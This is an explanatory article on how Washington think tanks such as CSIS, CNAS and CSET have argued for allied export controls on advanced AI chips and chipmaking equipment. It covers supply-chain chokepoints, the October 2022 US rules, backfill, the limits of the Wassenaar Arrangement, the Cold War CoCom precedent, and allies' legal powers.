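# Washington think tanks and the case for allied export controls on AI chips

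## Chip supply chains and the idea of a chokepoint

Export controls require sellers to get their government's permission before sending certain goods abroad. Since October 2022, the United States has used them to keep China from getting the most powerful chips for training and running AI systems, and the machines that make those chips. American firms design most of these chips, and firms in Taiwan and South Korea make them using machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. For this reason, a group of researchers in Washington has argued since about 2020 that such controls can work only if the few countries involved apply them together.

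Three institutions have published most of this work: the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Gregory Allen joined CSIS in April 2022 from the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. A year later he became the first director of CSIS's Wadhwani Center, which CSIS trustee Romesh Wadhwani set up with $5 million. Aalok Mehta now directs the centre, and by early 2026 the notes to CSIS's AI Policy Podcast listed Allen as a senior adviser. The main CNAS authors are Paul Scharre, who writes mostly on military AI, and Emily Kilcrease, a former US trade official. At CSET, Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn wrote the founding papers in 2020 and 2021, and Jacob Feldgoise, a senior data research analyst, has continued the work with newer market data.

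Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, paid for Allen's main paper on the subject, CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (October 2022). *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan 2021), CSET's fullest policy proposal, names no funder. CSIS takes no positions of its own, and not all its authors agree with Allen. Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead.

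### How an AI chip is made, and by whom

Designers at a firm such as Nvidia decide what a chip has to do, draw up a schematic of its circuits, and work out where each circuit will sit. A chip can have billions of transistors, too many to lay out by hand, so designers use electronic design automation (EDA) software. They also license ready-made blocks of circuitry, called core IP, from firms such as Britain's Arm.

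Nvidia owns no chip factory. It sends its designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms. The foundry builds each chip in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. A deposition tool adds a film of material, and another machine coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine then shines light through a photomask, a transparent plate that carries the circuit pattern, and the light dissolves the photoresist along the lines of the pattern. Etching tools carve the same lines into the film underneath, and a polishing tool flattens the surface for the next layer. There may be dozens of layers. When they are finished, other firms cut up the wafer, test the chips and put them in casings. Khan, Mann and Peterson (2021), in *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, note that a single chip often takes more than a thousand steps and crosses borders 70 or more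 times.

The industry labels each generation of chips with a length in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means a newer generation with more transistors in the same area. A chipmaker's lithography machines limit which generations it can make. Mass production at 5 nm needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML sells. The only other machines that can mass-produce chips at 28 nm and below are argon fluoride immersion scanners, the best of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines.

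Khan and colleagues estimated who supplied each step in 2019, counting firms by the location of their headquarters:

| Step | Largest suppliers | China |
|---|---|---|
| Design software (EDA) | United States 96% | under 1% |
| Core IP | United States 52%, Europe 43% | 2% |
| Chip design | United States 47%, South Korea 19% | 5% |
| Materials (wafers only) | Japan 56%, Taiwan 16% | 4% |
| Equipment for fabrication | United States 44%, Japan 29%, Europe 23% | 1% |
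| Fabrication | United States 33%, South Korea 22%, Taiwan 19% | 7% |
| Assembly, testing and packaging | Taiwan 29%, United States 28% | 14% |

The fabrication row covers every kind of chip and counts each factory under its owner's home country. Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated exposing bottlenecks* (2025) gives a more recent US share of wafer fabrication, 10%. Taiwan's TSMC dominates production of the most advanced processors, and its only competitors are South Korean and American firms. The 96% US share of design software is also a little high, because it counts Mentor Graphics as American. Germany's Siemens owns Mentor, which has 15% of the market by Khan's estimate.

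Equipment is the step that matters most for what follows, and no one country supplies all the tools a chip factory needs. The leading country varies by tool. Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, in *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive* (2025), put the Dutch share of lithography sales in 2024 at 79% and the Japanese share at 17%. American firms had 61% of deposition tools and 59% of dry etching tools.

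### When an input is a chokepoint

Khan and colleagues call an item a chokepoint only if chipmakers need it to produce advanced chips, only firms in the United States and allied countries produce it, and China has little or no ability to make it. This definition is narrower than a large market share, which does not by itself give a country power over its customers.

A country can dominate the market for a tool without controlling a chokepoint. Japan had 88% of the market for wafer handlers, the machines that move wafers around, according to Lin in *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, an article for CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory that uses data from around 2021. But the machines are fairly simple, and firms in five other places, including China, also make them, so a Chinese factory that lost its Japanese supplier could find another. It could not replace ASML, the only company that makes EUV machines.

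A supplier with a small market share can matter as much as a dominant one. Japan's Nikon sold only 9% of immersion scanners and the Dutch company ASML sold the rest, but if the Netherlands alone banned exports, Chinese buyers could still turn to Nikon. Khan therefore lists the smallest group of countries that would have to act together on each chokepoint. For EUV machines that is the Netherlands alone, and for immersion scanners it is the Netherlands and Japan. For atomic layer etching tools, which are needed to make some of the finest features, it is the United States, Japan and Britain. The United States can act alone on design software and the designs of certain processors, but on hardly any of the machines.

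Some chokepoints are also stronger than others. Khan thinks an item makes a better chokepoint if it is a physical object that is hard to steal or copy, it is expensive, making it takes know-how that nobody has fully written down, and economies of scale keep the number of suppliers small. An EUV machine, which is about the size of a bus and costs around $150 million, meets all of these criteria. Design software is a much weaker chokepoint than its 96% figure suggests, because customers can pirate it and refusing a licence doesn't affect copies already on their computers.

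Chokepoints can also weaken over time. In 2021 Khan counted the tools that polish wafers flat among the chokepoints, although the companion paper already rated China's ability in them as moderate. Feldgoise and Dohmen of CSET found that China's share of that market then jumped from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023, nearly all of it through one company, Hwatsing. American firms still have 60%, but it is getting harder to call the tool a chokepoint. In lithography, China gained almost no market share between 2019 and 2024. Feldgoise and Dohmen warn that market share lags behind innovation, so these figures would not reflect a promising Chinese prototype.

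### How a US control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of goods defined by their technical features. If a product is listed for a given destination, the exporter has to apply for a licence. The outcome depends largely on the review policy. Under the case-by-case policy that covered most chipmaking equipment in 2021, officials usually approved applications, and Khan concluded that the controls had no significant effect. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve. Khan wanted a presumption of denial for any sale to a Chinese chip factory, with Congress checking that officials applied it.

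BIS can also restrict specific buyers. Its Entity List names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, even for goods that anyone else could buy freely. A listed firm can evade this control by buying through a company that is not on the list.

The foreign direct product rule extends American law beyond the border. Without it, both tools would have little effect on a chip that a Taiwanese factory sells to a Chinese customer. CNAS's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022) explains that the version in the October 2022 controls covers any leading-edge graphics processor that a foreign firm makes directly from American technology or software, or even partly with American machines. Since every advanced factory uses American machines, the rule covers practically all such processors. Washington had tried the method in 2020 against the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, and TSMC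 complied.

### CSET's plan: keep China buying

Khan and Flynn stated their aim in the title of their April 2020 paper, *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*. Nine months later, Khan turned that aim into a decision tree for policymakers.

The decision tree starts with China's chip factories. If the Netherlands and Japan agree to withhold EUV and immersion scanners, controls on lithography might be enough, because a factory without scanners has no use for the machines used alongside them. If the Dutch refuse, the United States and Japan can withhold other tools, such as those for atomic layer etching and inspection. Khan expected that option to be more complicated and to work for less time, since China's best prospects for making its own tools lay outside lithography. If all three countries join, the controls can cover all of these tools, which would also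 show the Dutch and the Japanese that the United States was giving up sales of its own. The controls could also extend to photomasks, photoresists and the software that fits a chip design to a particular factory.

If China builds advanced factories anyway, the next step in the tree is to deny Chinese chip designers design software and core IP. Khan considered this a fallback, partly because of piracy and partly because American software firms would lose revenue.

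If the allies succeed on either branch, China will still have to import advanced chips or the designs for them, and the allies will have to decide what to let it have. Khan would refuse sales to the Chinese state, supercomputing centres, human-rights violators and anyone working with the military, but let everyone else keep buying chips for peaceful, commercial purposes. Private Chinese buyers were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, compared with about $15 billion in Chinese state subsidies to the country's own industry. Khan wanted the buyers' money to keep going to the allies, and warned that a broad ban on chips could do the US industry severe and irreparable harm. CSET's short version recommends barring exports of advanced equipment together with the Netherlands and Japan, then working with South Korea and Taiwan on targeted chip controls.

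Extending the controls to older technology would raise China's costs but also equipment makers' losses, and Khan estimated both. With a cutoff at 16 nm, the older chips that China could still make would be about five times as costly to use as 5 nm chips, and equipment makers in the three countries would lose about $920 million in gross margin over two years. A cutoff at 45 nm would raise the cost penalty to 25 times and the loss to $8.2 billion. Khan considered 45 nm the boldest choice and 28 or 16 nm more sustainable, and suggested that governments give the firms research funding equal to their losses.

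As part of the plan, Khan proposed that cloud providers vet large customers, because a Chinese company that cannot buy a chip can rent one in a foreign data centre. BIS issued a rule against such remote access through third countries much later, on 16 November 2026, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*.

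### The controls of 7 October 2022

The Biden administration used the same chokepoints, but all at once. Allen described the new policy as four linked restrictions, each blocking a workaround that the previous one allows.

Allen described the American export controls as "strangling with an intent to kill". China can no longer buy high-end AI chips. It might design its own, so the policy also targets Chinese chip designers by restricting American design software. About 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List already faced a presumption of denial if they tried to buy that software, but some could have pirated it. The foreign direct product rule now also stops factories anywhere in the world from making high-end AI chips for any Chinese designer. Because the designers could turn to factories in China, the policy cuts those factories off from advanced American equipment. China might then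 try to build the equipment itself, so BIS also restricted the American components that Chinese toolmakers would need.

Allen's threshold for chips is at least 300 trillion operations per second and an interconnect speed (the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips) of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The second condition excludes processors for single machines, such as games consoles, and covers those that work together in data centres. The first is a simplification. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created a new category for these chips, 3A090, with a threshold score of 4,800, as Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher report in CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. A chip's score is its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Allen's 300 is therefore right for 16-bit arithmetic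 (300 × 16 = 4,800), but the threshold for 8-bit arithmetic is 600.

The controls covered a chip only if it met both the performance and interconnect thresholds, so Nvidia could keep selling to China by slowing the interconnect. It did this with the A800, whose interconnect ran at 400 gigabytes per second. In October 2023, BIS dropped the interconnect test and extended the controls to some chips with performance scores as low as 1,600.

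The equipment limits depend on the kind of chip. According to Allen, they cover tools for making logic chips at about 16 nm and below, DRAM (short-term memory) at 18 nm and below, and NAND (long-term storage) with 128 layers or more. Factories already past those thresholds also lost access to much older tools. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, already had a 14 nm production line, which Khan reports brought in 1.3% of its revenue in early 2020. Allen read the rule as an attempt to shut that line down. Earlier American policy had aimed to keep China two generations behind, but this rule tried to push it back.

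Legally, the controls require exporters to apply for a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews most applications under a presumption of denial, which in Allen's view makes the rule a ban in practice. BIS decides case by case on equipment for factories in China whose owners are from the United States or certain friendly countries. This exception mattered a great deal to South Korea, whose firms had invested heavily in such factories. The United States had consulted its allies but acted alone, although Khan had advised against controls that other producing countries did not share. The Netherlands and Japan followed with their own controls in 2023.

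### Dependence or denial

Khan's plan and the October rule largely agree on equipment but disagree about who in China may have the chips. When a Chinese internet company buys Nvidia processors, Khan's plan is working, because the money goes to an American designer, a Chinese designer has one fewer customer, and the allies keep a supply that they can later cut off. The October rule exists to prevent that sale. Judged by China's dependence on American chips, the old approach was doing well in 2022, when Nvidia had an estimated 95% of AI chip sales in China.

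Khan and Allen disagree partly about whether anyone can tell a civilian buyer from a military one. Khan's plan depends on making that distinction. Allen thinks it can't be made, because China's policy of military-civil fusion gives the armed forces access to commercial technology. He cites a case from 2015, when the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its Xeon processors to China's National University of Defense Technology. The university kept building world-class supercomputers with Xeon chips it obtained through shell companies. This is only one case, but it is a problem for Khan's plan, because a military supercomputing centre is the sort of buyer the plan would refuse.

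The two policies also guard against different things. Khan worried about particular uses of the chips, namely nuclear weapons design, surveillance and military AI. A week after the October rule, BIS officials told a public briefing that the aim was to "maintain as large of a lead as possible", a phrase they took from the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan (Arnold & Porter, *US Government Expands Export Controls*, 2022). If the goal is a lead in AI as such, even chips for a shopping site's chatbot matter, because the same company can train better models on them, whereas those chips do no harm if the danger is a weapons laboratory.

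Denial, unlike dependence, gives Chinese chip designers a home market without their strongest competitor. Allen accepts that this objection would be sound against a ban on chips alone, but he relies on the other three restrictions to answer it, since a designer gains little from customers if no advanced factory will make its chips. His argument therefore depends heavily on the equipment controls. If China does learn to make advanced chips in quantity, neither policy will constrain it much, but under denial American firms will also have given up years of sales.

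The argument continued in November 2026. In *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another Washington think tank, Castro (2026) warned that sweeping new chip restrictions could weaken American firms and benefit their Chinese competitors. Emily Harding of CSIS took nearly the opposite view, saying in EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026) that some policymakers felt misled by the claim that selling chips to China would hold back China's own industry.

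## The argument that an allied coalition can be enforced

The October 2022 controls were American rules, and within a few months Allen and Kilcrease both warned that they would wear out unless other countries adopted something similar. Put together from their work and Khan's, the case for a coalition has five premises:

1. Advanced AI needs chips that governments can withhold.
2. The inputs for making those chips come from a handful of friendly countries.
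3. If only one of those countries restricts sales, firms in the others will take over the business.
4. The existing international bodies for export control cannot agree on restrictions against China.
5. Partners with controls of their own add enforcement capacity, and Washington no longer needs to apply American law to their firms.

If all five premises are true, a small group of producing countries can enforce export controls that neither Washington alone nor a worldwide body can. Critics have attacked every premise, with varying success.

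### Do withheld chips hold back AI?

Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) treats computing hardware as one of four things that decide national power in AI, along with data, talent and institutions. Hardware is the easiest of the four for a government to withhold. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm, and researchers can emigrate, but a chip is a physical object made in one of very few factories.

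The usual counterexample is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model cut $600 billion from Nvidia's market value in January 2025. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study for the *Texas National Security Review*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) cite experts who thought R1 rivalled OpenAI's models although DeepSeek had trained it on far fewer and less advanced chips. If a company can do that, withholding the best chips may achieve little.

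But DeepSeek used American chips, as Allen and his colleague Isaac Goldston describe in CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (2025). It reportedly trained an earlier model on Nvidia A100s that it had stockpiled before October 2022, and it trained R1 on Nvidia H800s, which BIS did not restrict until October 2023. DeepSeek is therefore good evidence that the controls came late and had gaps, but much weaker evidence of what a Chinese laboratory could do without American chips.

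More recent evidence is mixed, but it shows a very wide gap in computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centres for the research group Epoch AI. They identified the cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated from Huawei's sales which chips were inside. They put its capacity at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Of the other Chinese sites they reviewed in depth, only two were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, and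 attribute much of its difficulty in catching up to export controls.

The gap in finished models is only a few months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the best downloadable models with the first publicly available closed models to reach the same scores on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the true lag could be longer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag of open models at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks they can complete. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind.

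These findings are compatible. Figures for Huawei's output exclude the Nvidia chips that Chinese firms already own or rent abroad. Training one leading model takes only some of a country's chips, and the rest run experiments and serve users. A shortage may therefore delay China's best model less than it limits how many people can use it and how many ideas Chinese laboratories can test. The premise holds in this weaker form, but it still depends a good deal on chip sales to China. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that three million Nvidia H200s exported in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028.

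### The machines China already has

The best supported of the five premises is that the inputs come from a few friendly countries, as Khan's work on the supply chain showed. But these countries have already sold China many machines. In *The Lithography Loophole*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) count several hundred DUV machines in China. They expect these machines to print millions of high-end logic dies (the bare chips, before packaging) in 2026, and Huawei to build the dies into AI processors. According to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, Burn J. Lin, a former vice president of TSMC, predicted in October 2023 that SMIC could reach 5 nm with the equipment it was already using for 7 nm. Lind and Mastanduno report that SMIC has now done so, though with a much smaller share of usable chips than TSMC gets.

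None of this gives China a new supplier, and Fedasiuk and Torres want the allies to stop it from buying more DUV machines and upgrading those it has. But it does reduce what a coalition can achieve, because governments can block sales of new machines, and perhaps of spare parts for existing ones, without being able to take back the several hundred already in use.

### Backfill

The third premise is that when two countries make comparable tools, a control imposed by only one of them merely delays the buyer. Lam Research, an American company, and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese one, both make etching tools. Suppose a Chinese memory factory wants fifty etchers from Lam and BIS refuses the licence. If Japan has no matching rule, the factory can ask Tokyo Electron. Its engineers may need months to adapt their process to the Japanese machine, and the results may be worse at first. But the factory still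 gets built, Lam loses the sale, and Tokyo Electron has more money for research on its next model. If Japan refuses as well, the factory has to use Chinese etchers or go without.

This replacement trade is called backfill. In *The Only Way the U.S. Can Win the Tech War with China* (November 2022), Allen did not expect it to happen at once, because Japanese and European toolmakers mostly specialised in different machines from the American ones. He worried about the longer term, because Chinese customers bought 29% of the world's chipmaking equipment in 2021, and a market that large gives foreign firms a strong reason to develop substitutes.

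The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* reports that toolmakers outside the United States earned substantially more from restricted Chinese companies as American controls grew. McGuire (2025) told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that gaps in Dutch and Japanese controls were shifting market share away from American firms. The increase in revenue does not necessarily mean that these toolmakers took sales from American firms. Chinese factories were stockpiling imported tools of every kind, and some of those tools, such as Dutch immersion scanners, have no American equivalent.

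A different objection is that controls push China to build its own tools, whether or not the allies join in. Allen answers it in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. He points out that China's plans predate the controls, since a government roadmap from September 2015 called for domestic immersion lithography before 2025 and domestic EUV before 2030. His market data show that in 2023 Chinese toolmakers supplied 3.2% of the world's chipmaking equipment by value and 9.6% of what customers in China bought, though the research firm Bernstein puts the second figure at 15%. Research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew extremely fast before and after the controls, though a little more slowly after 2021.

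This is evidence against the simple claim that the controls caused the boom, but Allen qualifies it. Growth may have slowed because the 2022 rules cut Chinese toolmakers off from American parts and advice, or because their customers were stockpiling foreign machines. The data also omit Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, which publish no such figures and may be among the biggest investors. Allen also accepts that American policy made Chinese companies more eager to replace American suppliers. The memory maker YMTC and its suppliers assigned more than 800 people to this effort in 2019, when no significant American control applied to YMTC. They feared future controls, and a more careful policy might not have removed that fear.

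Three of Allen's CSIS colleagues, Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich, were gloomier. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, published in November 2024, they argued that broad unilateral controls had "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to stop using American tools. They wrote that Chinese factories were turning to domestic and third-country suppliers, and that American toolmakers were losing revenue that would have paid for research. RAND funded Allen's work, while theirs was funded by Applied Materials, the largest American toolmaker, and Onto Innovation, another equipment company, both of which have an interest in the answer.

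The two papers disagree less than their tone suggests. Allen asks whether the controls made China's toolmakers grow faster, while Reinsch and his colleagues ask who lost business. If some of that business went to Japan or Europe, that is an argument for bringing those countries in. Reinsch and his colleagues recommend new incentives for allies to join multilateral controls, and restraint on further American ones. Rapid growth of China's own suppliers would do more to weaken the case for a coalition. An article in American Affairs forecasts that by 2028 every new Chinese factory will be able to run with half its tools made in China. That would be a huge jump from 10 or 15% in 2023, but Allen's figures end too early to rule it out.

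### Why the existing bodies won't do

CSIS's Allen and Goldston explain why the Wassenaar Arrangement, the obvious forum for agreeing on such controls, can't deliver them. Its 42 member countries use it to coordinate lists of weapons and dual-use goods. Every member has to agree before an item goes on the list, including Russia, which has no wish to help. Members can usually add items only once a year, and even when nobody objects on political grounds, a new item can take up to three years. The founding document also rules out targeting any state or group of states, which is what controls on China do.

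A Wassenaar listing would not oblige members to refuse sales anyway. EUV machines are on the list, as Lind and Mastanduno note, but each government still makes its own licensing decisions.

Going outside Wassenaar raises a legal problem, which Emily Kilcrease described in *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* (War on the Rocks, 2023). Most of the producing countries had laws that let them control only what the multilateral bodies had agreed, apart from "catch-all" powers for goods that might help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Using those powers on a long list of commercial machines would have stretched them a long way. The problem proved smaller than it looked. The Netherlands relied on an article of EU law that allows national controls for reasons of public security, and Japan used a foreign trade act from 1949. Allen and Goldston conclude that a lack of legal powers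 cannot fully explain why allies have been slow.

It is less clear what should replace Wassenaar. CNAS's *Dual-Use Technology and U.S. Export Controls* (2023) recommends a new body of "techno-democracies" that could write controls aimed at particular countries. Lind and Mastanduno advise against it because a formal club would force governments that depend on trade with China to choose sides in public, and a country such as South Korea might decline to join. Washington would then have to threaten a partner it needed. Informal deals avoid this, but they take effect at different times, and Chinese buyers have used the gaps to stock up.

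### What partners add

Kilcrease's article also makes the fullest case that an allied coalition can enforce its controls. Under the October 2022 rules, BIS had to monitor a supply chain that runs through dozens of countries. A coalition divides that work among governments, which can each license and investigate their own firms. It also removes the need for extraterritorial rules such as the foreign direct product rule, because the United States doesn't have to prohibit a sale that Dutch law already forbids.

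Kilcrease's model was the response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In 2022 the United States extended its export controls to many foreign goods made with American technology, but exempted 37 countries once they had committed to equivalent steps. This gave governments an incentive to adopt their own controls, since doing so freed their companies from the American ones. She wanted Washington to make the same offer on chips and to press partners to close the re-export loopholes that had already appeared in the Russian case.

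Kilcrease thought each country should control the tools that its own firms dominate, plus any that could replace American ones, rather than adopt identical rules. She was willing to let allies keep selling harmless items, such as pencils, that American firms could no longer ship to listed Chinese factories. She wanted the whole European Union to back the Dutch because a larger coalition would be harder for Beijing to punish.

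The plan's weak point is the limited reach of each partner's laws beyond its own borders. No ally has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. Allen and Goldston give the example of Japan, which in July 2019 began to require individual licences for certain chipmaking chemicals going to South Korea. Japanese firms responded by legally making the chemicals at their subsidiaries in South Korea.

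American toolmakers have done much the same. Allen compared the three largest firms' sales to customers in China with US exports of chipmaking equipment to China. The two were almost equal in 2016, but by 2024 sales were 3.1 times exports because the firms were shipping from plants in other countries. Applied Materials makes roughly half of its equipment in Singapore, according to CSET's *Preserving the Chokepoints*. If Washington exempts a partner whose controls stop at its own border, that partner's firms can also supply China from plants elsewhere. American rules become redundant only when the partner's rules also cover its companies' operations abroad.

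The two cases also differ politically. The 37 governments acted on Russia because it had started a war in Europe. Kilcrease herself thought the main difficulty would be convincing partners that competition with China was equally urgent. An exemption rewards a government for passing controls but gives it no other reason to want them.

### The Cold War precedent

The United States has run a coalition of this kind before. From 1949 to 1994, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, kept lists of technologies that its members would not sell to the Soviet bloc. Allen cites its origins as an argument for acting together. In 1946, Britain sold the Soviet Union 25 jet engines on the promise that they would be for civilian use. Soviet engineers copied them for the MiG-15 fighter, which inflicted heavy losses on American aircraft in Korea. The shock helped persuade the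 allies to set up common controls.

In Lind and Mastanduno's account, CoCom probably delayed the Soviet military. A Pentagon official estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. But the control lists kept growing, since almost any advanced technology had some military use, and members' discipline weakened. By the 1970s they were asking for thousands of exceptions a year. French firms sold the Soviets advanced milling machines, and Japan's Toshiba, which had refused similar requests, decided to sell too. It and a Norwegian company supplied the equipment that made Soviet submarine propellers much quieter.

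The worst quarrel came after Poland declared martial law in 1981. Washington imposed sanctions and applied them to European companies helping to build a Soviet pipeline. Margaret Thatcher said Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend", and European governments told their firms to honour their contracts despite the sanctions.

Lind and Mastanduno think a coalition against China will have a harder time than CoCom did. The Soviet bloc never accounted for more than 10% of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China can also retaliate by withholding critical minerals. These are good reasons to expect friction even with governments that share Washington's view of the danger.

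Their other main finding is that Chinese firms are far better than Soviet factories were at absorbing the Western technology they get. Soviet spies and front companies obtained a great deal of it, but the factories had quotas to meet and no competitors, and they made poor use of it. Lind and Mastanduno suggest that scarcity may even be speeding up Chinese innovation. The evidence for this finding is thinner, and consists mostly of interviews and striking cases such as DeepSeek and Huawei's 2023 smartphone. None of it shows what the same companies would have done with unlimited access to American chips, and Allen points out that China came to dominate solar cells without any American controls to spur it on.

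Lind and Mastanduno want the United States to act with other suppliers. They accept that export controls almost always require such cooperation, and they advise keeping the list of controlled items short enough that the others stay in the coalition.

### An agreement that includes China

Even a coalition that held together could control which chips China gets but not what Chinese laboratories build with the chips they have. The best Chinese model is only about three months behind the best public American one, so this is a serious limitation for anyone whose main worry is dangerous AI rather than American leadership.

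Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison took up this worry in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, an October 2023 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. They argued from the history of nuclear weapons, where the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits despite their bitter rivalry because both saw that some outcomes would be disastrous for each of them. Kissinger and Allison considered the United States and China the only two AI superpowers, so they thought an understanding between the two countries would cover most of the danger, and they urged the two presidents to start talking. They recognised that AI is harder to limit than missiles because private companies build it and inspectors cannot count software as they can count warheads.

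An agreement of this kind would need something that can be counted, and chips are the best candidate. A coalition that controls the supply would know roughly how much computing power China has, and could offer more in return for limits that both sides accept. The two approaches could therefore support each other, but denying China chips uses up the bargaining power that a negotiator would want. Kilcrease described the October 2022 controls as a bet that hurting China's capabilities now was worth more than keeping leverage for later.

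Washington has since shown that it will bargain with chip controls. In the spring of 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip and American chip design software, and by August it had allowed them again, reportedly in exchange for Chinese concessions on critical minerals. Lind and Mastanduno think such trades undermine the aim of holding back China's military. The episode is mildly encouraging for Kissinger and Allison's proposal because Beijing made a concession to get the controls lifted, though it was only to ease a restriction on minerals. Allen argues that no American concession would persuade China to stop trying to make its own chipmaking equipment. That may well be right, but China could keep building its own equipment and still accept limits on the most dangerous uses of AI, provided the United States accepted them too.

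## What allies have agreed to, and whether to compel them

The Netherlands had begun to restrict sales to China well before the October 2022 rules. In 2019 the first Trump administration reportedly showed Dutch leaders classified intelligence about the dangers of selling EUV machines to China, and the Dutch agreed to limited controls. The trilateral deal of early 2023 went much further. The Netherlands and Japan promised to control chipmaking equipment under their own laws, without waiting for the Wassenaar Arrangement.

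### The 2023 deal and the rush to buy

Japan and the Netherlands both announced their plans in March 2023. Japan's controls, which covered 23 types of equipment, took effect in July, and the Dutch controls followed in September. Chinese factories used the months in between to buy equipment. Allen and Goldston's 2025 survey of allied export control law for CSIS cites a *Financial Times* analysis of Chinese customs data, which found that China imported $2.9 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2022 and $5 billion in the same two months of 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan. A 72% rise just before the two deadlines looks a lot like stockpiling, though some of it may have been ordinary expansion, or orders that American firms could no longer fill.

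According to Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, the Dutch did not in practice require a licence for older immersion lithography machines until September 2024, so Chinese firms stocked up on those too. The firms have used them for multi-patterning, which prints a single layer in several passes to produce finer features than one pass allows.

Even after they took effect, the allied controls were weaker than the American ones. Japan reportedly did not adopt a presumption of denial, and the Dutch government said it would judge each application case by case. Both insisted that they were not targeting any particular country. Allen and Goldston quote Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, on three other differences. Dutch and Japanese citizens could still help run advanced Chinese factories, and neither government had blacklisted Chinese chip companies or adopted specific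 controls on supplying China's own toolmakers. In the first three quarters of 2024, about half of Japan's sales of chipmaking equipment still went to China.

In *Choking on Export Controls?*, Kilcrease (2025) nevertheless called the deal a political success. Countries had agreed in peacetime, outside the usual bodies, on joint controls aimed at a problem specific to China. She credited persistent diplomacy, long technical consultations and the goodwill the Biden administration had built by working with Europe and Japan on Russia. But she called it "a single tactical victory", because the two allies never matched all the American controls. Both have added to their lists since 2023. For example, Japan proposed another 21 items in January 2025, and the Dutch additions that April included measuring and testing equipment.

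### Authority, capacity and will

Allen and Goldston think effective export controls need three things: the legal authority to impose them, the capacity to enforce them, and the will to do both. Their survey is mostly about authority. This is what they found as of March 2025:

| Ally | Own controls on chipmaking equipment | List of restricted foreign buyers | China-wide controls |
|---|---|---|---|
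| Netherlands | Yes, since 2023 | None | None |
| Germany | Yes, since July 2024 | None | None |
| Japan | Yes, since 2023 | Only for weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | None |
| South Korea | Law may allow them since August 2024, but not used | Only for UN sanctions | None |
| Taiwan | Yes | Yes | 12 categories of equipment |

None of the five had a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, so a company could escape a control by moving production abroad, as the Japanese chemical makers did in 2019. The five also did not use export controls to stop their citizens from working in advanced Chinese chip factories, although Taiwan and South Korea restrict some of that work under other laws.

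Allied capacity is limited as well. The United States gave BIS $222.4 million in fiscal year 2024, almost twice what Germany planned to spend on its export control office the following year. The European Union can require its members to demand licences, but it doesn't process applications or investigate violations. A national government could approve every application it received.

Allen and Goldston suspect that political will matters more than legal authority. Allied officials told them that after Russia invaded Ukraine, their governments used existing powers to do things they had thought would need new legislation. But former American officials said that allies did not really understand why Washington wanted the controls on China, or see how their own security depended on them.

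Allen and Goldston therefore make five recommendations. Allies should use their existing powers to stop their citizens from helping advanced Chinese factories. They should apply their controls on AI chips and related technology to all of China, since shell companies can easily get around a rule that covers only military buyers. They should also write their own versions of the foreign direct product rule. The last two recommendations, heavier penalties and more money for enforcement, are for Washington as well. In November 2024 BIS fined the chipmaker GlobalFoundries $500,000 for shipping wafers to a company on the Entity List, and the fine was only about 3% of the shipments' value. Allen and Goldston suggest that governments consider fines or prison sentences for individuals.

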